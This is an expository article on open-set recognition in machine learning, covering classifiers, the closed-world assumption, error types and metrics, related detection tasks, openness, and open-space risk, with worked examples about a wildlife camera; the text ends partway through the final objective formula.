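# Open-set recognition: naming known classes, rejecting unknown ones, and why a confidence threshold is not enough

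## Classifiers and the assumption that every class is known

In open-set recognition, a machine learning program receives an input, often an image, and must either name its class or label it "unknown" if it belongs to no class on the program's list. Ordinary classification assumes that the list is complete. An ordinary classifier learns from training examples, which are inputs that people have already labeled with the correct class, and then assigns one of those classes to every new input. Spam filters work this way, and so do programs that choose among candidate diagnoses.

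### From pixels to a label

A classifier might sort a wildlife camera's photographs into fox, deer and badger. Each digital image is an array of whole numbers between 0 and 255, with one number for each grey pixel or three for each coloured one, so a colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels holds 1.44 million numbers. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a set of slides from a university course on computer vision, uses a smaller example, an image of four grey pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. Dividing these values by 255 and rounding gives (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.0). An ordered list of numbers like this is a feature vector, and the space of all such lists is the feature space. Each image is a point in that space, which has four dimensions in this example.

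Raw pixels make poor features for real photographs. As the slides point out, moving the camera changes every pixel, even though the photograph still shows a deer. A deep neural network therefore puts a stack of layers between the pixels and the decision. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the numbers that reach the last layer serve as the feature vector. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) traces the idea to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons of 1962, which adjusted only the output unit's weights during training. Today's networks adjust all their layers. For the four-pixel image, the scaled pixels are adequate features.

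The classifier holds, for each class, one weight per feature and one constant, the bias. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias. The result is the class's logit, its raw score. Suppose the weights for deer are 0, 2, 1 and 0 and the bias is 0.3. The logit for deer is then 0 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.0 + 0.3 = 2.2. With weights 4, 0, 2 and 0 and no bias, fox gets 1.0. With weights 0, 0, 3 and 4 and no bias, badger gets 0.3. (The weights are invented for the purpose. The three logits are those of a worked example in the textbook section *Softmax Regression*, where the animals are a cat, a chicken and a dog.)

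Logits can be negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here zⱼ is the logit of class j, and the sum runs over all known classes. For logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, the exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which sum to about 13.1. The probabilities are therefore 0.21 for fox, 0.69 for deer and 0.10 for badger. The classifier returns the label "deer". Its confidence, the largest of the class probabilities, is 0.69.

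The probabilities from this formula depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from all three logits, which gives −9.0, −7.8 and −9.7, leaves the probabilities unchanged. Confidence therefore measures how far the best class leads its rivals, regardless of how high the scores are. Scaling the logits changes their differences, so doubling all three raises the confidence from 0.69 to 0.90, with the same label and no new evidence about the animal.

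A decision boundary is the set of points where the two best classes tie. If the first pixel brightened from 0.2 to 0.5, the logit for fox would rise to 2.2 and equal the logit for deer, giving each class a probability of about 0.47. If the pixel brightened slightly more, the label would change to fox. Each logit is a weighted sum, so this classifier's boundaries are flat and divide the feature space into regions, one per class. A deep network's boundaries are also flat in the space of its last features, but they can be very crooked in the space of pixels.

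Training sets the weights. For each training example, the program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. If the photograph shows a deer, the loss is 0.37. If it shows a badger, the loss is 2.30. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This shift depends on the probabilities minus the target, which assigns a probability of 1 to the correct class and 0 to the others. For a deer, the target is (0, 1, 0) and the difference is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10), so the step raises the logit for deer and lowers the other two. No target stands for "none of these". *Softmax Regression* also notes a side effect. Once the classifier gets every training example right, the loss can still fall if all the weights grow by a common factor, which drives the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without moving the boundaries.

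### Support vector machines and the RBF kernel

A support vector machine (SVM) places its boundary where it leaves the widest margin, the empty strip between the classes. The form that Cortes and Vapnik describe separates two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, by a plane w·x + b = 0 (a hyperplane when there are many dimensions). Training requires y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example and picks the solution with the smallest w·w, since the strip is 2/‖w‖ wide. For example, if foxes are at 1 and 2 on a line and deer are at 6 and 9, the boundary falls at 4 and the margin is 4 wide. Only the fox at 2 and the deer at 6, called the support vectors, determine the boundary, so moving the other deer from 9 to 90 would not change it. Where no plane separates the classes cleanly, a "soft margin" version allows violations but keeps their sum small. A new input gets its class from the sign of w·x + b. For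 three or more classes, a common method is to train one SVM per class against all the rest and choose the class with the highest score. The documentation of scikit-learn, a programming library, lists as a disadvantage of SVMs that these scores are not probabilities, which the library has to compute by an extra, computationally intensive procedure.

A flat boundary is often too simple to separate the classes well. An SVM can produce a curved one by replacing the product w·x with a kernel, a function that compares two inputs. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel measures how close the inputs are: K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them and γ is a positive number that sets how quickly the kernel's value falls with distance. With γ = 1, the kernel equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. The SVM stores its support vectors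 xᵢ, each with its label yᵢ and a positive weight αᵢ from training, and gives a new input x the score Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b. If deer are labelled +1 and foxes −1, stored deer near the new input raise its score and stored foxes near it lower the score. The boundary is still a flat hyperplane in a feature space of infinitely many dimensions, but the SVM never has to compute coordinates in that space because the kernel gives the products it needs directly.

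### The closed-world assumption

In their standard form, these methods all assume that each example belongs to exactly one class from a known set. *Softmax Regression* calls this the core structural assumption. The Stanford CS231n slides include a bracketed instruction beneath the definition of image classification to assume a given set of possible labels. The softmax formula builds in the assumption because its denominator sums over only the known classes. If a lynx walks past the camera, the probabilities for fox, deer and badger still add up to 1.

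The premise is related to the closed-world assumption, which Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, defined for programs that answer questions from a database. Under this assumption, whatever the program cannot prove from the database counts as false. In Reiter's first example, an airline's database has no entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, so the user concludes that there is no such flight. In another, a school has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and the database records that a and b teach student B. If a user asks who does not teach B, the program answers c and d under the closed-world assumption, but under the open-world assumption it can name nobody, because the database contains no negative facts.

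The assumption is useful because negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones, and listing them all may be impractical. But it presumes total knowledge. Reiter writes, "There are no gaps in our knowledge," and adds that anyone unsure whether a teaches student C could not use the assumption. Reiter also held that most applications warrant it. That seems right for an airline, which knows its own timetable. Knowledge is not this complete in every application, however, and AI research soon took up the contrary case. *Analyzing the Roles of Descriptions and Actions in Open Systems* (Hewitt and de Jong, 1983) examined open systems.

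A classifier makes a more restrictive assumption than Reiter's database does. A database search for a flight can return nothing, but the three-class classifier always returns one of its classes. If fox and badger score low, it returns deer, whatever is in the picture. Writers on machine learning mostly call this the closed-set assumption. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) defines it as the condition that training and test data come from the same label space and the same feature space. *Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2023) explains that conventional classifiers divide the entire feature space among the known classes, so an input from any other class must fall in a region that already has a known label, in some cases with a high class probability.

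### Known classes, known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Inputs from outside the list of known classes differ in whether the training data contained anything of their kind. Geng and colleagues base their terms on a remark by the American politician Donald Rumsfeld about "known knowns".

A known class, such as deer for the wildlife camera, has labelled training examples, and the system is meant to name it. A known unknown is a kind of input that appeared in training only under the label "none of the known classes". For example, the camera's owner may have collected photographs of passing hikers and labelled them "no animal of interest". Training on such a collection gives the classifier an explicit "other" class. The lynx is an unknown unknown if no lynx appeared in the training photographs, including those in the "other" class.

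These terms describe the training data, not human knowledge, so a lynx can be an unknown unknown even though every zoologist can identify one. If the owner later adds lynx photographs to the "other" pile, lynxes become known unknowns from the next round of training. Geng and colleagues illustrate the division with digits and letters. Five digits (1, 3, 4, 5 and 9) are the known classes, five letters (Z, I, J, Q and U) are the known unknowns, and the remaining digits, which are never included in training, are the unknown unknowns. The letters come from a different dataset than the digits, and learning to reject a Z does not ensure that a classifier will reject a 7.

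Geng and colleagues add a fourth group, "unknown known" classes, for which the system has no training images but does have a description, such as a list of attributes. Recognising these is a separate problem called zero-shot learning.

### Measuring the errors

Suppose the camera takes 400 photographs and a classifier labels each one, with "unknown" as a possible label. The table gives invented counts for the label "deer".

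| The photograph shows | Labelled "deer" | Labelled otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| a deer | 80 | 20 |
| a fox or a badger | 5 | 195 |
| a lynx | 35 | 65 |

Precision is the share of "deer" labels that are correct, here 80 out of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of actual deer that received the label, 80 out of 100, or 0.80. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.73 and is closer to the lower value than the ordinary average is. Without the lynx row, precision rises to 0.94 and the F-measure to 0.86, while recall stays at 0.80. A closed-set test has no lynx row, so it would produce only these better figures. With several known classes, researchers often compute the F-measure for each and average the results.

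All three measures depend on the threshold for answering "unknown", but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, where the score can be the confidence or any other number that should be higher for known inputs. Suppose three photographs of known animals have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two photographs of lynxes, an unknown class, have 0.7 and 0.5. The known animal scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5. The AUROC does not measure whether the classifier names known classes correctly. A classifier with an AUROC of 1 might still call every fox a badger, so the accuracy on the known classes should be reported too.

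## What open-set recognition asks for, and how it differs from classification, detection and novelty detection

### The task and its three errors

An open-set classifier for the wildlife camera has four possible answers: fox, deer, badger and "unknown". In general, an open-set classifier maps each feature vector to one of K known labels or to "unknown". *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026), a paper on an electronic nose for plant disease, writes this function as g: ℝᵈ → 𝒦 ∪ {unknown}, where d is the number of features and 𝒦 is the set of known classes.

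A classifier with an "other" class for hikers has K + 1 answers too, but "unknown" must cover the lynx as well.

An open-set classifier can make three kinds of error, as Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, set out. Misidentification means naming the wrong known class, for example calling a badger a fox. False rejection means answering "unknown" to an input from a known class. False acceptance means giving a known label to an input from an unknown class. The camera's 400 photographs might divide like this (the counts are again invented):

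| The photograph shows | Right class | Wrong known class | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fox, deer or badger (300) | 255 | 15 | 30 |
| a lynx (100) | – | 40 | 60 |

The classifier made 15 misidentifications, 30 false rejections and 40 false acceptances. A stricter threshold for accepting inputs would turn some of the false acceptances into correct rejections. But it would also reject some of the 255 inputs that the classifier labelled correctly, and it would turn some misidentifications into false rejections, which are still errors.

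van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, score classifiers with a pair of rates. The correct classification rate is the share of known inputs that the classifier both accepts and names correctly, here 255 of 300, or 0.85. The false positive rate is the share of unknown inputs that it accepts, here 0.40. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) prefers this curve to the AUROC, which covers only the choice between known and unknown. It also prefers the curve to an F-measure averaged over K + 1 classes, which treats "unknown" as just another class, although accepting a stranger may have quite different consequences from confusing two known classes. The curve has a blind spot of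 its own. If the classifier had rejected the 15 misidentified animals, the correct classification rate would still be 0.85.

### Which errors the neighbouring tasks count

Several older tasks resemble open-set recognition, and their names often overlap. The tasks are easiest to tell apart by which errors count against a system in each.

| Task | Wrong known class | Known input rejected | Unknown input accepted |
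|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set classification | counts | cannot occur | never tested |
| Detection or verification of one class | cannot occur | counts | counts |
| Novelty detection | ignored | counts | counts |
| Out-of-distribution detection | usually a separate score | counts | counts |
| Open-set recognition | counts | counts | counts |

Novelty detection is the task closest to open-set recognition. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey that sorts five such tasks into one scheme, defines it as finding test inputs that fall into no training category. The answer is yes or no, even if the training data contain many classes. A novelty detector that made the same decisions as the open-set classifier about which of the 400 photographs to accept would be right about 330 of them, the 270 known animals it accepted and the 60 lynxes it rejected.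 The open-set classifier is right about only 315, because it gave 15 of the accepted animals the wrong name.

Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat novelty detection more narrowly, as the extreme case of open-set recognition in which there is only one known class (K = 1). Yang and colleagues allow any number of known classes. Under either usage, misidentifying one known class as another is not a possible error, because the first has only one known class and the second doesn't require the system to name the class.

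Open-set recognition is harder to distinguish from out-of-distribution detection, which means finding test inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. In classification, these are usually inputs from other classes. Yang and colleagues hold that in that case the two fields solve the same problem, since both must also tell the known classes apart. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) keeps this grouping. The fields differ mostly by convention. Researchers in open-set recognition usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, whereas researchers in out-of-distribution detection treat one whole dataset as known, such as the object photographs of CIFAR-10, and take the unknown inputs from another, such as the house numbers of SVHN.

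Yang and colleagues also say that open-set recognition, unlike out-of-distribution detection, discourages the use of additional training data in principle, but open-set methods do use such data in practice. Van den Bergh and colleagues train open-set classifiers on real known unknowns and trace the practice back to the earliest methods. The remaining difference is that out-of-distribution detection is broader. It extends to other learning tasks, and some of its methods model only the density of the data, without classifying it.

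Anomaly detection and outlier detection are less similar to open-set recognition. An anomaly detector on an assembly line may have to flag a scratch on a familiar product, which involves no new class. Outlier detection has no separate training stage, since the program receives all the data at once and picks out the items that differ markedly from the rest.

### Detection as recognition with one class of interest

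*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition. It starts by distinguishing classification, which assumes a given set of classes to tell apart, from recognition, which assumes only that a system can recognise some classes within a much larger space of things it cannot. For simplicity, the definition covers a single class of interest. The training data contain positive examples of that class and negative examples from other known classes, and the test adds classes absent from training. A solution must keep down both the error on the training data and the open-space risk, which is the risk of labelling regions far from any data.

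Object detection, the task of finding a certain kind of object in an image, fits this pattern with one known class (K = 1). If a biologist is looking for one species of fish, everything else the camera records is a negative. Face verification also fits, because the system checks one claimed identity and anyone else could be an impostor. In the fish example, "unknown" means "not the fish", which includes both familiar and unfamiliar negatives.

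Scheirer and colleagues treat detection as a special case of open-set recognition only when knowledge of the possible classes is very limited. If a camera watches a conveyor belt that carries only two products, detecting one of them is ordinary two-class classification, because both classes are known. Benchmarks can also remove the openness. Jain, Scheirer and Boult (2014), in *Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion*, point out that the background classes in PASCAL VOC, a popular detection challenge, follow the same distribution in training and testing. A detector can therefore do well there without ever meeting a new kind of background.

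Detectors were usually binary classifiers trained on a modest number of positives and often millions of negatives from thousands of classes. Scheirer and colleagues consider this appropriate if the negatives are a good sample of what the detector will be used on. Otherwise, what it learns to reject depends on which classes somebody happened to collect. They call this "negative set bias", a term from earlier work, and quote Zhou and Huang's remark that "each negative example is negative in its own way". Suppose the negatives for a deer detector are foxes, badgers, hikers and empty forest. Long legs and a brown coat separate deer from all of these, so the detector can learn those features alone and accept a horse as a deer. Adding photographs of horses to the negatives would help where more photographs of foxes would not, but the detector could still mistake other animals missing from the training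 set, such as llamas, for deer.

Jain and colleagues saw a sign of the extra difficulty in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a large image-recognition competition. The best classification entry had an error rate of 11.1 per cent, while the best detection entry reached a mean average precision of only 22.6 per cent. The comparison is suggestive at most, because the two figures measure different things and a detector must also locate the object, which is difficult even if every class is familiar.

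### What one-class and binary classifiers each get wrong

Because negatives are so hard to sample, one option is a one-class classifier, which learns from examples of a single class and accepts whatever resembles them. Jain and colleagues describe three common kinds. The simplest fits a Gaussian distribution to the training points and rejects any input whose density falls below a threshold. Support vector data description finds the smallest hypersphere that encloses almost all the training points. A one-class SVM treats the origin of the feature space as the only member of a second class and separates the training points from it by the widest possible margin.

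None of these methods makes any assumption about what the negatives look like. Jain and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a figure that shows two known classes, 1 and 2, and a group of question marks for inputs from unknown classes. A one-class SVM with an RBF kernel, trained only on class 1, draws a region that excludes the question marks but includes most of class 2, because it was trained without examples of that class. A binary SVM with the same type of kernel, trained on both classes, separates them correctly. But its region for class 1 includes all the question marks, because there were no training examples in that area to limit it. Jain and colleagues tuned the settings by cross-validation, so poorly chosen settings do not explain either failure.

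The one-class model produces misidentifications, and the binary model produces false acceptances. The figure is only an illustration and doesn't show how often real data look like this, but reports from practice are consistent with it. Geng and colleagues describe two ways of extending one-class classifiers to several known classes. One pools all the known classes into a single class, which discards the information that distinguishes them and performs poorly. The other fits a separate one-class model to each class, but its novelty detection is also rather weak.

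### Is it novelty detection plus multiclass recognition?

Each model in the figure is right where the other is wrong, so it is natural to combine them. In 2019 Boult and colleagues described open-set recognition as roughly novelty detection plus multiclass recognition. Yang and colleagues take a view close to this, saying that open-set recognition differs from novelty detection with many classes only in also requiring classification.

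Taken literally, the formula describes a two-stage pipeline, which many systems follow, including the electronic nose. A closed-set classifier gives a probability for each known class, and a separate novelty score measures how unfamiliar the sample is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the answer is "unknown"; otherwise it is the most probable class. The same pipeline would probably work for the figure with the question marks, with a one-class model of both known classes together rejecting the unknowns and the binary SVM classifying whatever passed.

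Van den Bergh and colleagues measured how far the contributions of training and postprocessing add up. They combined five training methods with five postprocessors, which compute a label and a familiarity score from a trained network's outputs. For training methods that used only the known classes, the contributions were almost independent. One postprocessor, GHOST, added about 1.5 points after either of two such methods.

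The effects of training and postprocessing were no longer independent once large networks were trained with known unknowns. In the hardest of three test set-ups built from ImageNet, the known unknowns closely resembled the known classes. There, the postprocessor PostMax raised the score by 8.3 percentage points when combined with a network that had an extra "other" class, but lowered it by 1.2 points with a network trained to give known unknowns small feature vectors. That training had also shrunk the feature vectors of known classes that resembled the known unknowns, and where known and unknown inputs overlap in feature space, no postprocessor can separate them.

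There is also a theoretical reason for the "roughly". A simple pipeline decides whether to accept an input without regard to how doubtful its label is. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out what the best rule would be for somebody who knew the distributions of both known and unknown inputs. Let k(x) be the density of known inputs at the point x, u(x) the density of unknown inputs, and π the share of unknown inputs in the test. Rejecting a known input costs ε₁, accepting an unknown one costs ε₂, and correctly rejecting an unknown one costs ε₃, which may be zero. The best rule computes the score

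s(x) = r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · π/(1 − π) · u(x)/k(x)

and accepts the input if s(x) is below ε₁. Here r(x) is the expected loss from the best available label. If a wrong label costs 1, r(x) is 1 minus the probability of the most probable known class, given that the input is known at all.

The consequence is easiest to see if all three errors cost 1 and a correct rejection costs nothing. The condition for acceptance then simplifies to

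π · u(x) < (1 − π) · k(x) · maxᵧ p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability of class y for a known input. The left side is proportional to the probability that the input is unknown, and the right side, in the same proportion, to the probability that it belongs to the best single class. A novelty detector that minimises its own errors leaves out the last factor, so it compares "unknown" with all the known classes together.

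A photograph taken at dusk might show a fox with probability 0.30, a deer with 0.25, a badger with 0.05 and something unknown with 0.40. The known classes total 0.60, so the novelty detector accepts the photograph, and the second stage labels it a fox. The joint rule chooses the most probable of the four options, which is "unknown", and so has a 40% chance of being right instead of 30%.

The best label for an accepted input is always the one that the best closed-set classifier would give, so engineers can build that classifier first and separately. Only the decision to accept has to account for doubt about both whether the input is known and which label is right. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derive a rule of the same form from a limit on the share of inputs that a system may reject. Their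 rule has adjustable weights for the three errors, and when the weight on misidentification is zero, it reduces to the ratio of the two densities, which is pure novelty detection. It also reduces to this ratio if the known classes never overlap, because the label of a known input is then never in doubt.

Franc and colleagues compared the rules on synthetic data. They required each rule to accept at least 70 per cent of the known inputs and at most 20 per cent of the unknown ones, then measured the share of wrong labels among the known inputs it accepted. That share was 15.7 per cent for the density ratio alone and 13.3 per cent for the combined score. A rule based only on doubt about the label could not meet both limits. The ranking of the two simpler rules depended on the metric, since the density ratio had the higher AUROC (0.88 against 0.76) but the label-doubt rule had the larger area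 under the OSCR curve (0.86 against 0.82).

The joint rule brings a real but modest gain in this test, but it requires the density u(x), which nobody can know for unknown unknowns. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge this about their own version and then construct estimates. The pipeline also needs a stand-in for u(x). Its novelty score depends on a guess about where unknown inputs lie, even if the designer never states that guess.

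### A new breed, a blurred dog and a picture with two objects

The definition does not settle what belongs to a class, yet whether an input is unknown depends on this. Suppose a system has learned from photographs of poodles, beagles and terriers, and a husky appears. The husky is unknown if the known classes are the three breeds, but if the only known class is "dog", labelling it "unknown" is a false rejection. Yang and colleagues make the same point about a hot-dog detector, for which French and American hot dogs should ideally count as one class.

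The list of labels determines the right answer, but it does not tell the learning program how far to generalise, because the training photographs are the same whether the label is "dog" or "poodle". A list with both labels would be worse, because a husky would be known under "dog" and unknown under "poodle". Scheirer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an example is either positive or negative for the class of interest, never both, so classes cannot nest.

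A blurred photograph of a beagle still shows a known class, but the input looks different. Researchers call this covariate shift, as opposed to semantic shift, in which the class changes. By the definition, the right answer is "beagle". But blur can move the feature vector far from all the training data, and a system that rejects distant inputs will then reject the beagle. Erlygin and colleagues describe such an error, in which their model assigns the corrupted input a probability of nearly 1 of being unknown and so estimates the risk of a false rejection as close to zero.

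A sharp picture of a stranger shows one particular unfamiliar person, while a poor picture of anybody could be of many different people. Their remedy is therefore to add a penalty to rejections based on evidence that fits many identities. The penalty leaves the answer unchanged but flags it for a person to check.

Some users would still want the system to reject the blurred beagle. Yang and colleagues mention medical imaging as a field where a model may have to reject anything that deviates from its training data, and Franc and colleagues count a noisy input as a proper ground for rejection. This is the older idea of a reject option, which lets a classifier decline doubtful inputs even when all the classes are known. But open-set recognition gives the same answer for an animal that isn't on the list and a picture too poor to identify. The owner of a wildlife camera needs to know which it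 is in order to decide whether to extend the list or clean the lens.

A picture with two objects does not fit the definition, because the function returns a single answer. If the system knows deer but not lynx, and a picture shows one of each, both "deer" and "unknown" leave out one of the animals. Jain and colleagues suggest that a system for overlapping classes might return every class whose probability exceeds a threshold. That would work for a deer next to a fox, if both are known classes, but it would still miss the lynx, because one sufficiently probable class is enough to prevent the answer "unknown". A detector that first divides the picture into one region per animal restores the single-answer setting, but it has to find the outline of an animal it has never seen.

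### Open-world recognition

Open-set recognition does not include learning the classes it rejects, so the lynx is still labelled "unknown" on the hundredth night. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) defines a larger task, open-world recognition, in which the system also learns new classes. First, an open-set classifier labels each input with a known class or with 0, the provisional label for unknown inputs. A labelling process then sorts the unknown inputs into classes and adds any new classes to the list of known ones. Finally, an incremental learning step adds recognition functions for the new classes to the existing ones.

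Bendale and Boult assumed that people supply the labels, although ideally the whole process would be automatic. At the wildlife camera, a zoologist would go through the rejected photographs and label forty of them "lynx", after which the system would treat lynx as a known class. One could also retrain the whole system for every new class, but Bendale and Boult objected to the computing time, which was then five or six days for a network with 1,000 classes. Each new function must also limit its own open-space risk, so that adding the lynx class does not claim a region of feature space where other unknown animals might fall.

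Writers use these terms inconsistently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that some call open-set recognition itself "open world machine learning". Conversely, *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (2026), on assistants that learn to recognise things belonging to a particular user, has "open-set" in its subtitle but requires the assistant to give each new concept its own identity. It criticises the usual methods for only labelling new concepts "unknown".

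### Openness

Tests of open-set recognition differ in how many strangers they contain. Scheirer and colleagues proposed a measure of this, which they named openness:

openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes) )

The target classes are those that the system has to identify. The value is 0 if the training, testing and target classes are the same, and it approaches 1 as the number of testing classes grows. The square root makes the value rise gradually instead of getting close to 1 after only a few testing classes are added.

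Jain and colleagues train on the digits 0 to 5 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and test on all ten. With the six training digits as targets, openness is 1 − √(12/16), or about 0.13. For the camera with three known animals and one unknown, the lynx, it is 1 − √(6/7), or about 0.07. With a hundred unknown species instead of one, it would be about 0.76.

Geng and colleagues found a flaw in the formula. A system might train on ten classes, have only three of them as targets, and face fifteen in the test. Openness is then 1 − √(20/18), or about −0.05, although five of the fifteen test classes are new and a negative value has no meaning. They argue that the targets should not matter, since openness depends on what the training data contain and what the test adds. Their version puts the number of training classes in the place of the number of target classes:

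openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes / (training classes + testing classes) )

The example now gives 1 − √(20/25), or about 0.11. The value for the digits stays at 0.13 because their target and training classes are the same. Geng and colleagues call their version only relatively more reasonable and accept that better ones may be possible.

In the corrected form, openness depends only on the ratio of testing classes to training classes. Six known classes out of ten give the same value as sixty out of a hundred, though telling sixty classes apart is presumably harder. The formula also doesn't account for how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones. Adding a lynx to the test raises openness as much as adding a bicycle, though a lynx is far easier to mistake for a known class such as fox. The three ImageNet set-ups that van den Bergh and colleagues used become harder from the first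 to the third because the unknown classes grow more similar to the known ones.

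## Open-space risk and empirical risk

Openness describes the makeup of a test, but training requires a quantity that a learning program can lower by changing the classifier. Scheirer and colleagues start from the standard account of learning, in which a program minimises risk (average loss), and add a term for regions that contain no data.

### From ideal risk to empirical risk

Let L(x, y, f(x)) be the loss when a classifier f gives the label f(x) to an input x whose true class is y. The loss is zero for the right label and never negative. Let P(x, y) be the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of input and class. The ideal risk is the average loss over this distribution:

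R_I(f) = ∫ L(x, y, f(x)) dP(x, y)

If a wrong label has a loss of 1, the ideal risk is the share of all future photographs that the wildlife camera's classifier will get wrong. The integral for this risk covers every class that may appear, including lynxes and llamas.

Nobody can minimise the ideal risk, because nobody knows P. The usual substitute is the empirical risk, the average loss over the n training examples:

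R_E(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

For closed-set classification this is a reasonable exchange. The training examples come from the same distribution as the test inputs, so for any fixed classifier the average approaches the ideal risk as examples accumulate. With unknown classes it does not. A million more photographs of foxes, deer and badgers would improve the estimate of the loss on those three animals but would reveal nothing about the loss on lynxes. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, make the gap explicit by splitting the risk in two:

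(1 − α) · R_k(f) + α · R_u(f)

Here R_k is the average loss on known classes, R_u is the average loss on unknown ones, and α is the weight on the unknown classes, for example their share of the test inputs. The training data provide an estimate of R_k but not of R_u.

### Why minimising empirical risk is ill-posed

In the early twentieth century, the mathematician Jacques Hadamard called a problem well posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and a slight change in the data changes the solution only slightly. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. Scheirer and colleagues note that minimising empirical risk is, in general, ill-posed, and simple examples show that it can fail each condition.

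Minimizing empirical risk may have no solution. A softmax classifier that makes no training errors has no best weights, because scaling them up always lowers its loss. A solution may also not be unique. A lookup table that returns the correct label for each training photograph and "deer" for everything else makes no training errors. Neither does a table that returns "fox" for everything else, though the two disagree about almost every possible photograph.

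The fitted weights can be unstable. Suppose a program fits a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to two training examples, with features (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), that both have a target score of 1. The weights (1, 0) fit perfectly. If the second target changes from 1 to 1.01, the only perfect fit is (0, 1). This 1% change in one target moves all the weight from the first feature to the second.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty that favours simple or smooth functions. If the program minimises the squared error plus 0.01 × (w₁² + w₂²), the best weights are about (0.498, 0.498) before the change and (0.498, 0.502) after it. The w·w term that an SVM minimises is a penalty of the same sort.

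Regularisation can produce a single, stable answer, but that answer may still be wrong far from the data. Scheirer and colleagues describe the maximum margin as weak knowledge about open space, because it keeps the boundary away from the examples on the assumption that errors will occur near the boundary. This works well between foxes and deer, but there may be no examples on the other side of the deer to define a second margin, and the label "deer" then extends without limit.

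### The open-space risk ratio

When presenting the standard approach, Scheirer and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Alex Smola, who called approximating P by the training data "the only way out". They doubt that it is the only way, because the designer also knows where the positive examples lie and that, far from all data, there is no good basis for assigning any known class's label.

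They illustrate the value of this knowledge with an imaginary oracle that identifies open space, here meaning the places where no known class occurs. Even without training examples, one could build a weak recogniser that accepts whatever the oracle does not mark as open. But defining open space as everything outside the true region of the class would be circular, since finding that region is the recognition problem, so the working definition has to be cruder. Bendale and Boult take a large ball Sₒ that contains all the positive examples and remove a small ball of radius r around each of them. The remainder is the open space O. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, traces this form to a later paper by Scheirer's group.

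To turn distance into a penalty, Scheirer and colleagues invoke the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probability if there is no reason to prefer one. In open space, every label, known or unknown, would then be equally likely. They see at once that this cannot define a probability over an infinite space, because a constant positive density has an infinite total. So they stay within the large ball and make the penalty proportional to volume:

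R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_Sₒ f(x) dx

The function f(x) is 1 where the classifier accepts x as the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. The numerator is therefore the volume of open space that the classifier accepts, and the denominator is the volume of everything it accepts within the ball. "Volume" means Lebesgue measure, which is length in one dimension, area in two, and so on. For several known classes, *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) takes the union of their accepted regions and computes the fraction of its volume that lies in open space.

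Suppose the training data fill a disc of radius 1 inside a disc of radius 10, and the ring between them is the open space. The table gives the open-space risk of three accepted regions.

| Accepted region | Its area within the outer disc | Its area within the data disc | Open share |
|---|---|---|---|
| half-plane through the centre | 157.08 | 1.57 | 0.99 |
| central strip of width 1 | 19.99 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
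| the data disc itself | 3.14 | 3.14 | 0 |

In d dimensions, with data in a ball of radius r_y and an outer ball of radius rₒ, the half-space has a risk of about 1 − (r_y/rₒ)ᵈ, which quickly approaches 1 as d grows. In one experiment, Scheirer and colleagues describe each image by 3,780 numbers that record the directions of its edges. With that many dimensions, the half-space's risk is within a quadrillionth of 1 even when the outer ball is only one per cent wider than the data ball.

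### The full objective

Open-set recognition, as Scheirer and colleagues define it, means finding the function that minimises the open-set risk:

minimise over f in H:  R_O(f) + λᵣ · R_E(f(V̂ ∪ K̂))

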